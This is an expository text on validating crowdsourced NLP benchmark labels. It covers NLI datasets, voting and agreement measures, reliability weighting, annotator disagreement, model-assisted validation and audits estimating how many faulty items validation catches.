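The table shows how much of each of three NLI corpora was validated. Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) built the Indonesian corpus, *IndoNLI*. Computer science students wrote part of it, and five of the researchers wrote a harder part used only for testing.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI | IndoNLI, by students | IndoNLI, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the corpus | 570,152 | 432,702 | 14,728 | 3,008 |
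| Validated pairs | 56,951 | 40,000 | 4,489 | 3,008 |
| Share validated | 10.0% | 9.2% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Validators per pair | 4 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

Extra workers validated every development and test pair in SNLI and MultiNLI, and in MultiNLI they validated no others. Builders have good reason to start with these pairs, because a mislabelled test item distorts the scores directly, while a mislabelled training item is one bad example among hundreds of thousands. Validating only some of the pairs also saves a lot of money. Four votes on every SNLI pair would have required about 2.28 million judgements, compared with about 228,000 for the pairs that Bowman and colleagues validated.

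Mahendra and colleagues reduced the cost further by asking for more votes only when the early ones disagreed:

1. Two validators label the pair. If both choose the writer's label, it becomes the gold label.
2. Otherwise a third validator labels the pair. If any label now has three of the four votes, it becomes the gold label.
3. Otherwise a fourth validator votes, and a label with three of the five votes becomes the gold label. If there is none, the pair gets no gold label.

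Stopping once three votes agree never changes the gold label, because three votes are already a majority of five. In the SNLI item about the two smiling men, the second validator chose entailment and everyone else chose neutral. The third validator would have cast the third vote for neutral, so the fourth would not have been needed.

To compare costs for 1,000 items, assume that 25% need a third validator, 5% need a fourth, and each judgement costs 10 cents. The two percentages are close to those for the student-written pairs in IndoNLI, where 1,155 of 4,489 pairs (25.7%) needed a third validator and 237 (5.3%) needed a fourth.

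| | Four validators for every item | More validators only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements from the first two validators | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Judgements from the third | 1,000 | 250 |
| Judgements from the fourth | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 4,000 | 2,300 |
| Cost | $400 | $230 |

The sequential scheme saves 42.5% here. Mahendra and colleagues report smaller savings, 33.8% for the student-written pairs and 34.8% for the expert-written ones, because they also count the writer's own label for each pair. A builder has to pay the writer in either case, so the larger figure better reflects the savings on validation.

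The saving shrinks when items are more contentious. If 40% of the items needed a third validator and 20% a fourth, the scheme would use 2,600 judgements, a saving of 35%. Even if every item went through all the rounds, it would need no more judgements than the fixed scheme, though it would take longer because each round must wait for the previous one.

The builder loses information about how contested the items are, because an item that stops after three matching votes might have ended up 5–0 or 3–2. Some common measures of agreement also require the same number of votes on every item. A builder who wants to report such figures can still collect all four votes on a random sample.

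Wolfson and colleagues set no fixed limit on the number of workers. When a step called for a list, such as all the winners of a prize, two workers answered it, and the researchers accepted the answer if the lists overlapped enough. For example, lists of ten and eight names with eight in common would pass. Otherwise, they gave the step to one more worker at a time until two lists matched. This gives every step an answer, but the more people answer a hard question, the more likely two of them are to make the same mistake. Mahendra and colleagues limited this risk by giving up on a pair after the fourth validator.

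### Finding validators who do the work

Crowdsourcing sites let employers restrict a task to workers with a high approval rate, the share of their past work that employers accepted. Bowman and colleagues required a very high approval rate for SNLI's validators but still found random guessing in an early batch. They deleted those labels and restricted the task to about 30 workers they trusted.

In their survey, Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between approval-rate filters and the quality of work. The filters also push workers to do a lot of badly paid work to reach the threshold. Klie and colleagues instead recommend a paid qualification test, in which workers first do a few sample tasks. In their survey, 26% of publications reported filters and 18% reported tests. Wolfson and colleagues used both. They accepted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks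 and an approval rate above 95%, then held a trial for each type of task and hired the best performers.

When a closed group of trusted workers does the validation, one validator's own idea of where neutral ends and contradiction begins can affect thousands of pairs, much as a productive writer's habits can affect a whole benchmark. If SNLI's 30 or so validators did nearly all the work, each gave about 7,600 judgements on average.

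Good workers can also become careless, so benchmark builders often mix in items whose answers they already know. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues labelled 1% of the validation pairs themselves and paid validators $1 each time they chose the same label. With 40,000 pairs and four validators per pair, the bonuses would have cost at most $1,600. As long as validators can't tell which pairs carry the bonus, they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

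One known item in a hundred is enough to motivate workers but not to catch every guesser. A validator who labels 500 pairs sees about five known ones. A guesser choosing among three labels at random usually gets one or two of the five right, and gets all five right once in 243 times. A careful validator who matches the researchers 90% of the time usually gets four or five. But a validator who labels 100 pairs sees only about one known item, which a guesser gets right a third of the time. A builder who expects many workers to do only a few items each should therefore use more known ones. Klie and colleagues found such control questions in 9% of the publications.

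### Crowd workers or experts

Ordinary readers are a natural choice for labelling sentence pairs about photos, but it is less clear whether they can judge the quality of a multiple-choice question. Balepur and colleagues decided against using crowd workers for their rubric, citing a finding by Moore, Fang and colleagues (2023) that crowd workers and experts disagree on 25% of such judgements (*Crowdsourcing the Evaluation of Multiple-Choice Questions Using Item-Writing Flaws and Bloom's Taxonomy*).

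The 25% figure is hard to interpret on its own, partly because experts also disagree. In *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods*, two raters with long experience of writing such questions disagreed about whether the wording was ambiguous in 12.5% of them, but never about whether a question had more than one correct answer. So part of the gap between crowd workers and experts probably exists because some rules are vague.

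How often flaws occur matters even more. Balepur and colleagues also used 4,123 existing judgements of student exam questions, only about 7% of which recorded a flaw. A validator who called every question sound would disagree with the experts on just 7% of these judgements but would find no flaws. Crowd workers who disagree with experts 25% of the time would look far worse, even though they might be finding most of the flaws and raising many false alarms. They might also be finding few flaws, so a builder choosing between crowd workers and experts needs to know the share of real flaws that each group finds.

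Xu and colleagues paid their expert reviewers at least $35 an hour for at least five minutes per question, so each review cost at least about $2.90, some 240 times as much as a clarity rating. To limit this expense, they had the cheaper raters remove unclear questions first. Balepur and colleagues reduced the reviewing needed by having one researcher apply the rubric to all the sampled questions and a second judge only 50 random cases for each rule, to check that the first was consistent. The two agreed more than 80% of the time. According to Klie and colleagues, crowd workers are the most common choice for creating and labelling data, and experts for validating it.

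### Language models as validators

The idea of using a language model for such work became popular in 2023. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

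Wolfson and colleagues had both a worker and GPT-4o answer each step that had a single answer, and a second GPT-4o prompt checked whether the two answers agreed. If they did not, more workers answered the step, one at a time, until two answers agreed. Workers earned 20 cents for each of these roughly 82,000 steps, so adding a second worker to all of them would have cost about $16,400. Using the model saved most of that if disagreements were rare. The researchers also checked the final answer to every complete question themselves.

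This arrangement works best when the worker and the model make different mistakes. If the model is wrong and the worker is right, the only added expense is paying another worker. If both give the same wrong answer, the error goes undetected. Such shared errors are fairly likely for yes-or-no questions, which made up nearly half of the steps, because there is only one wrong answer.

Models can also apply a rubric. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models with human judgements on the 19 rules. Two of the best, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on 81% and 82% of the judgements of benchmark questions, compared with 74% for calling every question sound. On the student exam questions they agreed 87% and 86% of the time, compared with 93% for calling every question sound. They found real flaws in the exam questions, but raised so many false alarms that their overall agreement fell below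 that baseline. Models are better suited to picking out questions for a person to check than to deciding which questions to drop.

Builders who pay only people may still be getting judgements from models. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers secretly use models. It comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), who repeated an older summarising task on Mechanical Turk, recorded workers' keystrokes and used a program to recognise machine-written text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later analysis that found little sign of chatbots in survey data overall, though they appeared to have completed 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk.

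Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that less experienced researchers may be missing some cases. The survey does not measure how many workers use models, since a researcher could say yes after one suspicious answer. Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those who expected it had taken precautions. Most often they warned workers not to use models or added attention checks, and about a third disabled copying and pasting.

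The precautions and warning signs in this survey concern written text. The 44 researchers relied mostly on a machine-like writing style and unusually quick answers, and 64% mentioned each. A validator who only picks a label produces no writing to judge, so apart from an admission by the worker, speed is almost the only sign left.

Secret use of a model would also make the votes less independent. Suppose validators working alone are wrong on 10% of items, their mistakes are unrelated, and the writer's label is correct. At least three of four validators would have to make the same mistake to outvote the writer, which would happen on fewer than 0.4% of items. If all four copy the same model, and the model is wrong on 10% of items, they would outvote the writer on all of those. They would agree perfectly and do as well on the known items as honest validators.

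Model-assisted validation is circular if it uses the same model the workers used, because a worker who copied GPT-4o's answer to a step would nearly always pass a comparison with GPT-4o.

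## Turning validators' votes into gold labels

Most benchmark builders choose the gold label by majority vote. In SNLI and MultiNLI, a label needs three of five votes, one of which is the writer's own. If no label gets three, the item gets a dash instead of a gold label, and researchers leave it out when they evaluate models.

Because the writer's vote counts, the intended label needs only two of the four validators to become the gold label, while any other label needs three. The writer's vote is also fixed before the sentence is written. If the form asks for a definitely false caption, the vote is "contradiction", even if the caption the worker writes may be true or false.

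### What a majority can correct

Suppose each of the five voters is right on 85% of items and their mistakes are unrelated. The correct label wins if three, four or five of them choose it:

10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ = 0.138 + 0.392 + 0.444 = 0.973

The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four voters are right. Voting cuts failures from 15% of items to under 3%. If wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong labels, 0.8% of items get a wrong gold label and 1.9% get none.

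The calculation changes when voters share a mistake. For example, many people will wrongly accept the statement that a price is back where it started after a shop raises it by 10% and then cuts it by 10%. The table compares ordinary items with trap items like this one, assuming that each voter gets a trap item wrong with probability 0.7.

| Voters | Ordinary items with a correct majority | Trap items with a wrong majority |
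|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 87.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 90.1% |

If 5% of a benchmark's items contain a trap, five voters leave 6.7% of all items with a wrong or missing gold label, and traps account for 4.2 of those 6.7 points. Nine voters reduce the total to 5.0%, but traps then account for 4.5 points, because adding voters corrects more of the unrelated mistakes while making shared mistakes more likely to win the vote.

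The same difference shows up when the writer's label is wrong. At least three of the four validators will choose the correct label, and so overrule the writer, 89% of the time on an ordinary item and 8% of the time on a trap item.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that the majority converges on the right label as the number of voters grows, provided that voters err independently and do better on average than random guessing. The guarantee does not apply to the price question, because only 30% of voters get it right, while guessing between true and false would be right 50% of the time.

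### How much agreement SNLI and MultiNLI reached

Bowman and colleagues report that 98% of the validated SNLI pairs had at least three matching votes, which they took as a sign of broad consensus. The figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because 63% of items would get a gold label even if five people clicked at random among three labels (153 of the 243 possible combinations of votes contain at least three matching ones).

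Unanimous votes are much better evidence. All five voters agreed on 58.3% of SNLI pairs, compared with the 1.2% expected from random clicking. Williams and colleagues found almost the same pattern in MultiNLI. Neither team reports how often exactly three votes matched, but *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) counts such items in the development sets. Its counts give approximate values for the middle rows.

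| Votes for the most popular label | SNLI | MultiNLI | Random clicking | Pairs of voters who agree, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.3% | 58.2% | 1.2% | 10 |
| 4 | about 25% | about 24% | 12.3% | 6 |
| 3 | about 15% | about 16% | 49.4% | 3 or 4 |
| 2 (no gold label) | 2.0% | 1.8% | 37.0% | 2 |

Individual votes matched the gold label 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MultiNLI. These figures are inflated too, because each vote helps to choose the label it is compared with. Workers who chose labels at random would match the gold label 65% of the time on items that received one.

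Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. To calculate it, one first takes each item and finds the share of pairs of voters who chose the same label. In the SNLI item about the two smiling men, four voters chose neutral and one chose entailment, so 6 of the 10 pairs agree. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement, P. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all votes. Then:

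kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than chance. SNLI's kappa is 0.70. Its three labels are about equally common, so chance agreement (Pe) is 3 × (1/3)², or one third, and observed agreement (P) must be 1/3 + 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.80. Two workers who read the same pair therefore give the same label about 80% of the time. The table gives the same result: 0.583 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.80. Williams and colleagues report no kappa for MultiNLI, but the same calculation gives about 0.69.

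Kappa also differs by label. It is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. If one worker chooses contradiction, a second will choose it about 85% of the time, compared with 73% for neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspect their kappa is on the low side because a large pool of workers did very unequal amounts of the work. They attribute part of the disagreement to real uncertainty about what a sentence implies.

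Researchers conventionally call agreement above 0.8 strong and around 0.6 acceptable. Inel, Draws and Aroyo, in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, warn that such scores measure how consistent the raters are, not how good the data is. If every voter gives the same wrong answer to the price question, agreement on it is perfect but the gold label is wrong.

### Giving reliable voters more weight

A plain majority treats a careful worker and a guesser alike. In 1979, the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each voter's reliability from the votes themselves, without any known answers:

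1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate how often each voter picks each label when a given label is correct. With three labels, this makes nine rates per voter.
3. Work out the most probable label for each item again, trusting voters with low error rates more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

Nine rates are hard to estimate for a worker who has labelled twenty items. Qing, Endriss and colleagues therefore used a simpler version in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, which estimates a single accuracy for each worker from how often they agree with the most popular label. With K labels, the vote of a worker with accuracy a gets the weight log((K − 1) × a / (1 − a)).

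With three labels, a voter who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 3.64, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 1.10. If one of the more accurate voters says entailment and three of the less accurate ones say neutral, entailment therefore wins narrowly, by 3.64 to 3.30. A voter who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who does worse than that has a negative weight, so their vote counts against the label they chose.

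Qing and colleagues tested this on three language tasks with ten crowd votes per item and compared the results with expert labels. They counted a tie as a failure, which lowers the plain vote's score because ten voters often tie. The last column shows an estimate of the plain vote's score if a coin toss settled each tie between a right and a wrong label.

| Task | Items | Weighted vote | Plain vote | Ties in the plain vote | Plain vote with coin tosses |
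|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text imply another? | 800 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 65 | 89.7% |
| Which sense of "among"? | 150 | 82.7% | 81.3% | 6 | 83.3% |
| What type of question? | 300 | 86.7% | 85.7% | 7 | 86.8% |

On this estimate, weighting helped clearly on only one task. Much of the gain there came from giving less weight to a few bad workers. When Qing and colleagues removed six voters who had labelled many items and often disagreed with the rest, the plain vote rose from 85.6% to 91.1%. Weighting helped more consistently with fewer voters. With five to seven votes per item, it was significantly better than the plain vote on all three tasks, except for the "among" task at seven votes.

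Simulations also suggest that the benefit of the Dawid–Skene method over majority voting depends on who is voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a test with twelve simulated voters, two of whom did worse than chance. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. The gap shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points when mediocre voters replaced the two bad ones. It grew to about 9 to 11 points when voters found one category harder than the other, because Dawid–Skene estimates a separate error rate for each category.

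Weighting votes can also give worse labels than a plain majority. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the Dawid–Skene method beats the majority when a few experts work among many guessers, but does worse when workers are experts on only one type of item, because it also gives their votes more weight on items they don't understand. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) reports that weighted methods tend to do worse than a plain majority when their estimates of workers' reliability are poor, which is more likely with few voters per item.

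SNLI probably had little to gain from weighting its validators' votes by reliability, because its builders had already excluded workers who guessed. Reliability would be easy to estimate for the 30 or so trusted validators, who each labelled thousands of pairs. The writers' labels would be harder to weight, since 2,500 people wrote the 57,000 validated pairs, or about 23 each.

No weighting of votes by agreement corrects mistakes that workers share. A worker who answers every misleading item correctly disagrees with the majority on most of them and so loses weight.

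### Items on which readers really differ

Majority voting assumes that each item has one right label and that other votes are mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this assumption by asking 50 workers to rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Workers gave their ratings on a slider running from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

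If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single cluster around the true answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single bell curve and another that could use several, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. For example, workers split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The extra clusters usually helped predict the held-back ratings, so they were not just a product of the particular people who had answered.

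In a smaller experiment, ratings spread out further as raters saw more text. Their variance was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph. If raters disagreed only because they imagined different circumstances, more context should have brought their ratings closer together. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory, partly because a longer text is also more tiring to judge.

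Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. From SNLI and MultiNLI, which use three-way labels, they took only the development items on which exactly three of the original five votes matched. They also used the whole development set of αNLI, a benchmark that asks which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. Each αNLI item originally had a single label.

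Researchers studying disagreement can't use agreement between workers to check the quality of their work, so Nie and colleagues tested workers on items that at least 95% of earlier voters had labelled the same way. Workers had to pass an entrance test of five such items and then a training round, and one in ten of their later items was a hidden check. Workers whose accuracy fell below 75% were removed.

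| | SNLI | MultiNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with 100 new votes | 1,514 | 1,599 | 1,532 |
| Items whose majority label changed | 25.0% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| Changed items as a share of the whole development set | 3.8% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Items on which a second panel of 100 chose the same majority label as the first (200 items each) | 94% | 86% | 97% |

The changed labels include two very different kinds of item. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original votes were three for entailment and two for neutral, but 93 of the 100 new voters chose neutral. The old gold label was an accident of the small sample, made more likely by counting the writer's own vote. If 93% of readers choose neutral, five fresh votes would produce a majority for entailment on 0.3% of such items. When the writer has already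 voted for entailment, only two of the four validators need to agree, which happens on 2.7%.

Another caption describes someone gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new votes split 50 to 50, and more votes will not produce a meaningful winner. Such near-ties are common enough that, even with 100 voters in each panel, the two panels chose different majority labels on about one in seven of the contested MultiNLI items (last row of the table).

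SNLI's gold labels can also hide differences in how many workers chose them. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, used 180 SNLI pairs, each labeled by 1,000 workers. A hypothesis about "a group of men walking together", written for a caption about a man and a woman, has the gold label contradiction, but only 54% of the workers chose that label and 41% chose neutral. For another contradiction, that a boy opening gifts is being punished, 84% chose the gold label, yet scoring against gold labels penalizes a model equally for missing either one.

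### Separating mistakes from other readings

Hundreds of votes can show that readers disagree, but not whether one side is wrong. The price question would also split a crowd into two stable groups, even though one of them has made a mistake. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve this by asking people for their reasons and later asking whether they stood by them.

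Four annotators (the first author and students of computational linguistics) labelled 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could choose several labels for an item but had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

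In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasoning. Neutral is the only label left, so the original disagreement came from mistakes.

The annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels they had given to the 500 items, 129 (14.7%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also state that 37.6% of items contained self-identified errors, but 129 wrong labels can affect at most 25.8% of items. The larger figure probably includes items on which one annotator withdrew an explanation but another annotator's explanation still supported the label.

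Even after the errors were removed, items had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, down from 1.76, so much disagreement remained. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that allows several labels per item, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the test was whether most other annotators accepted an explanation. Some of this rise is automatic, because the second round removes labels that others reject.

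Weber-Genzel and colleagues also compared ways of finding the errors. Of the 100 labels that the other three annotators had supported least, 47 were errors. Of the 100 that the fewest ChaosNLI voters had chosen, 35 were errors, and a random 100 would include about 15. They conclude that a few trained annotators can find errors better than a large crowd. The comparison favours the annotators, though, because their own group had made the errors and they had read the explanations.

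The method relies on annotators judging their own labels fairly. An annotator may abandon a defensible reading after seeing three colleagues disagree, or defend a bad one. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that whether errors are more common on ambiguous items depends on what counts as an error. When they counted votes against the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, though part of that is circular because they identified ambiguous items from the voting patterns. When they counted only labels that the original annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. So people often voted against the consensus on these items and still stood by their answer, as one would expect if both readings were reasonable.

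In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators with language models, which wrote explanations and then scored them. Before the scoring step, most of the models had produced a reason for all three labels on every item, so a model's ability to justify a label is weak evidence that the label is plausible. Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models on the human labels and tested how well they predicted the 100-vote distributions of other ChaosNLI items. Removing the errors that the annotators had found made the predictions worse, and the gap between predicted and actual distributions grew from 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. Perhaps the crowd makes some of the same mistakes as the annotators, in which case a model trained on cleaner labels will predict the crowd less well. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the same data to model how each annotator reasons.

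### Whether to drop contested items

A benchmark builder can drop or keep an item that readers disagree on. Bowman and Dahl count an item as faulty if sensible people differ on it, which is a reason to drop it. A benchmark with one gold label per item can't reward a model for a reasonable minority reading. On the parachute item, whether a model gains or loses a point depends on which half of the crowd happened to vote first.

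Nie and colleagues found evidence that contested items contribute little to accuracy scores. Models from 2020 got about 90% right on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than chance. Most of the errors the best models shared were on contested items. Nie and colleagues therefore doubt that comparing models by their accuracy on these items is useful.

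They would keep the contested items. Like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, they argue that ambiguity is part of language and that a model should be able to predict how readers will divide, which a test can measure only if it includes such items. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the human votes on a scale from 0 to 1. On the SNLI items, the best model's distance was 0.22, while a second panel of 100 people came within 0.06 of the first. On the MultiNLI items, no model did better than giving all three labels equal probability. Accuracy would not have revealed this, since the least accurate model was sometimes among the closest to the human votes.

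Keeping contested items in this way is expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to 5 cents a vote. At 5 cents, collecting 100 votes on each of 10,000 test items would cost $50,000, compared with $2,000 for four validators per item.

Dropping contested items is cheaper, but five votes don't reliably show which ones are contested. Suppose a builder keeps only unanimous items, which also tends to make the test easier for models. A clear item, on which 93% of readers agree, would fail this rule 30% of the time, while an ambiguous item that splits readers evenly would pass it 6% of the time.

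Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a benchmark builder can remove mistakes and still keep real disagreement, where people stand by their different readings. Their procedure took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, which limits it to small test sets. If a benchmark ranks models by accuracy, it is reasonable to drop the most contested items from the main score, provided the builder still publishes them with all their votes. SNLI and MultiNLI were released with the individual votes, so Nie and colleagues could find the contested items years later and ask 100 more people about them.

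## How many faulty items a validation pass catches

Benchmark builders usually report how many items their validators changed or removed. In SNLI, Bowman and colleagues found that the majority label differed from the writer's on 6.8% of validated pairs, and that another 2.0% had no majority. Williams and colleagues report slightly lower figures for MultiNLI.

Validators of factual questions can change far more. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes a benchmark whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award. Question writers took their questions from Wikipedia tables, and a second person checked every question and answer. For *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a Chinese and English benchmark that builds on HellaSwag, paid annotators filtered a Chinese base set and then a larger set of question variants.

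| Benchmark | Items checked | Unchanged | Relabelled or corrected | Dropped, or no gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 56,951 | 91.2% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| MultiNLI | 40,000 | 92.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| SATA-Bench, final review | 1,650 | not reported | not reported | 5.6% |
| ListQA | 10,032 | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| HellaSwag-Pro, base set | 12,960 | not reported | not reported | 5.2% |
| HellaSwag-Pro, variants | 24,260 | not reported | not reported | 53.8% |

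The SATA-Bench questions had already passed a clarity rating by five workers. Xu and colleagues report that experienced annotators then dropped 93 of them, 47 for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for quality problems. But the released benchmark has 1,604 questions, only 46 fewer than the annotators started with, so they may have dropped just 2.8%.

A validation pass's catch rate is the share of truly faulty items that it removes or corrects, and none of these percentages measures that. Suppose validators drop 5% of a benchmark. If 5% of the items were faulty, they may have caught every fault, but if 25% were faulty, they caught at most a fifth of them. MultiNLI's lower share of relabelled pairs could mean that its writers made fewer mistakes or that its validators noticed fewer.

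The percentages also combine real faults with other changes. Sometimes validators reject or relabel a sound item, and sometimes they change a pair on which readers disagree. In ListQA, most corrections fixed typos or phrasing.

A pass that drops more items does not necessarily leave a cleaner benchmark. HellaSwag-Pro reports a check of 100 random entries from each filtered set against its guidelines. Annotators had dropped ten times as large a share of the variants as of the base entries, yet five of the sampled variants broke the guidelines, compared with two of the base entries. The samples are too small to show that the filtered variants were worse, but they give no sign that the variants were better.

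### Measuring the catch rate with an audit

To estimate a catch rate, a builder needs to know how many faulty items got through. An independent audit can provide this:

1. Auditors who took no part in the validation re-read the items that validators removed and count the truly faulty ones.
2. They check a random sample of the accepted items. The share of faulty items in the sample estimates the residual error rate.
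3. Multiplying that share by the number of accepted items gives an estimate of how many faulty items remain.
4. The catch rate is the number of faulty items caught, divided by the number caught plus the number remaining.

Suppose validators remove 80 of 1,000 items, and auditors find that 60 of the 80 were faulty and 20 were sound. The auditors then check 200 of the 920 accepted items and find 6 faulty ones, or 3%. About 28 faulty items therefore remain (0.03 × 920), and:

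catch rate = 60 / (60 + 28) = 68%

The 20 false alarms are about 2% of the sound items.

The estimated catch rate depends heavily on the six faulty items in the sample. A 95% confidence interval for 6 in 200 is 1.4% to 6.4%, so between 13 and 59 faulty items may remain, and the catch rate could be roughly 50% to 82%. One more or fewer faulty item in the sample would move the central estimate by about four percentage points.

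Auditors also need to be better at spotting faults than the validators were. On an item like the price question, ordinary auditors will mostly accept the same wrong answer as ordinary validators. The estimated residual error rate will then be too low and the estimated catch rate too high.

The HellaSwag-Pro figures give a rough catch rate of about 73%, with a range from 44% to 91%. Annotators dropped 673 entries from the base set and kept 12,287. The authors' audit of their own benchmark found 2 faulty entries in 100, which implies about 246 among those kept. The estimate assumes that all the dropped entries were faulty, and the catch rate was lower if some were sound.

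For SNLI, the closest substitute for an audit is ChaosNLI, whose new votes changed the majority label on 3.8% of the development set. The original validators had relabelled 8.8% of pairs or left them without a gold label. Counting both groups as faulty items gives a naive catch rate of 70%. But some of the 3.8% are near-ties with no clear right answer, and others may be wrong only because the validators outvoted a correct writer. ChaosNLI also skipped pairs with four or five matching votes, and on some of those the workers could have made the same mistake.

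### What ListQA's audit allows

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited a random sample of 481 released questions, covering all eight topics and both question types. They compared each answer with its Wikipedia table and found errors in 8 questions (1.7%, 95% interval 0.8% to 3.2%). At that rate, about 150 of the 9,045 released questions are faulty, though the number could be from about 76 to 294.

The number of faults that validators caught depends on which of their changes count as catches. The table shows the catch rate under four definitions.

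| What counts as a caught fault | Questions | Catch rate | Range from the audit's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contained inaccurate data | 768 | 84% | 72% to 91% |
| The team discarded the question | 987 | 87% | 77% to 93% |
| The question was vague | 2,502 | 94% | 89% to 97% |
| The team corrected or discarded the question | 6,075 | 98% | 95% to 99% |

The last definition is too broad, since the most common complaint was typos and grammar (3,565 cases), and few of those would have made an answer wrong. Counting only discarded questions is too strict, because the team also corrected some answers with wrong facts or missing items. The number of faulty questions can't be worked out from the categories, because one question could have several problems and the paper does not report which problems led to a discard.

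The catch rate depends most on whether vague questions count as faulty. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe vague phrasing as a surface problem when they discuss the validation pass, but ambiguous wording caused most of the eight errors in their audit. If ambiguity counts as a fault in a released question, it should also count as one when validators catch it. The catch rate is then probably above 90%. The rate for factual errors is also likely to be higher than the 84% in the table, because that figure treats all 150 remaining faults as factual.

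However, these estimates include only faults that can be found by checking the source table. The auditors and validators compared answers with the same Wikipedia table, so neither group would notice an item missing from it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not check completeness against other sources. They also did not report an audit of the discarded questions, some of which may have been sound.

### False alarms

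*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) describes a dataset for testing whether models can check claims about images. GPT-4o extracted labels, such as the date and place that a claim gave for its image, from articles that professional fact-checkers had written about the claims. Two crowd workers then compared the labels with each article, for up to 20 articles from each of 22 fact-checking organisations.

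The researchers excluded 33 of the 79 workers for failing too many attention checks. Even so, at least one of the two validators objected to 24.2% of the labels, and both objected to 3.4%. Geng and colleagues then checked every label in the test set against the articles and found only 0.7% wrong or partly wrong.

If the labels in the crowd's sample were about as accurate as those in the test set, 1,000 of them would include about 7 wrong ones. Dropping every label that either validator rejected would remove 242, at least 235 of them correct. Dropping only those that both validators rejected would remove 34, at least 27 of them correct, but would miss any wrong label that only one validator noticed.

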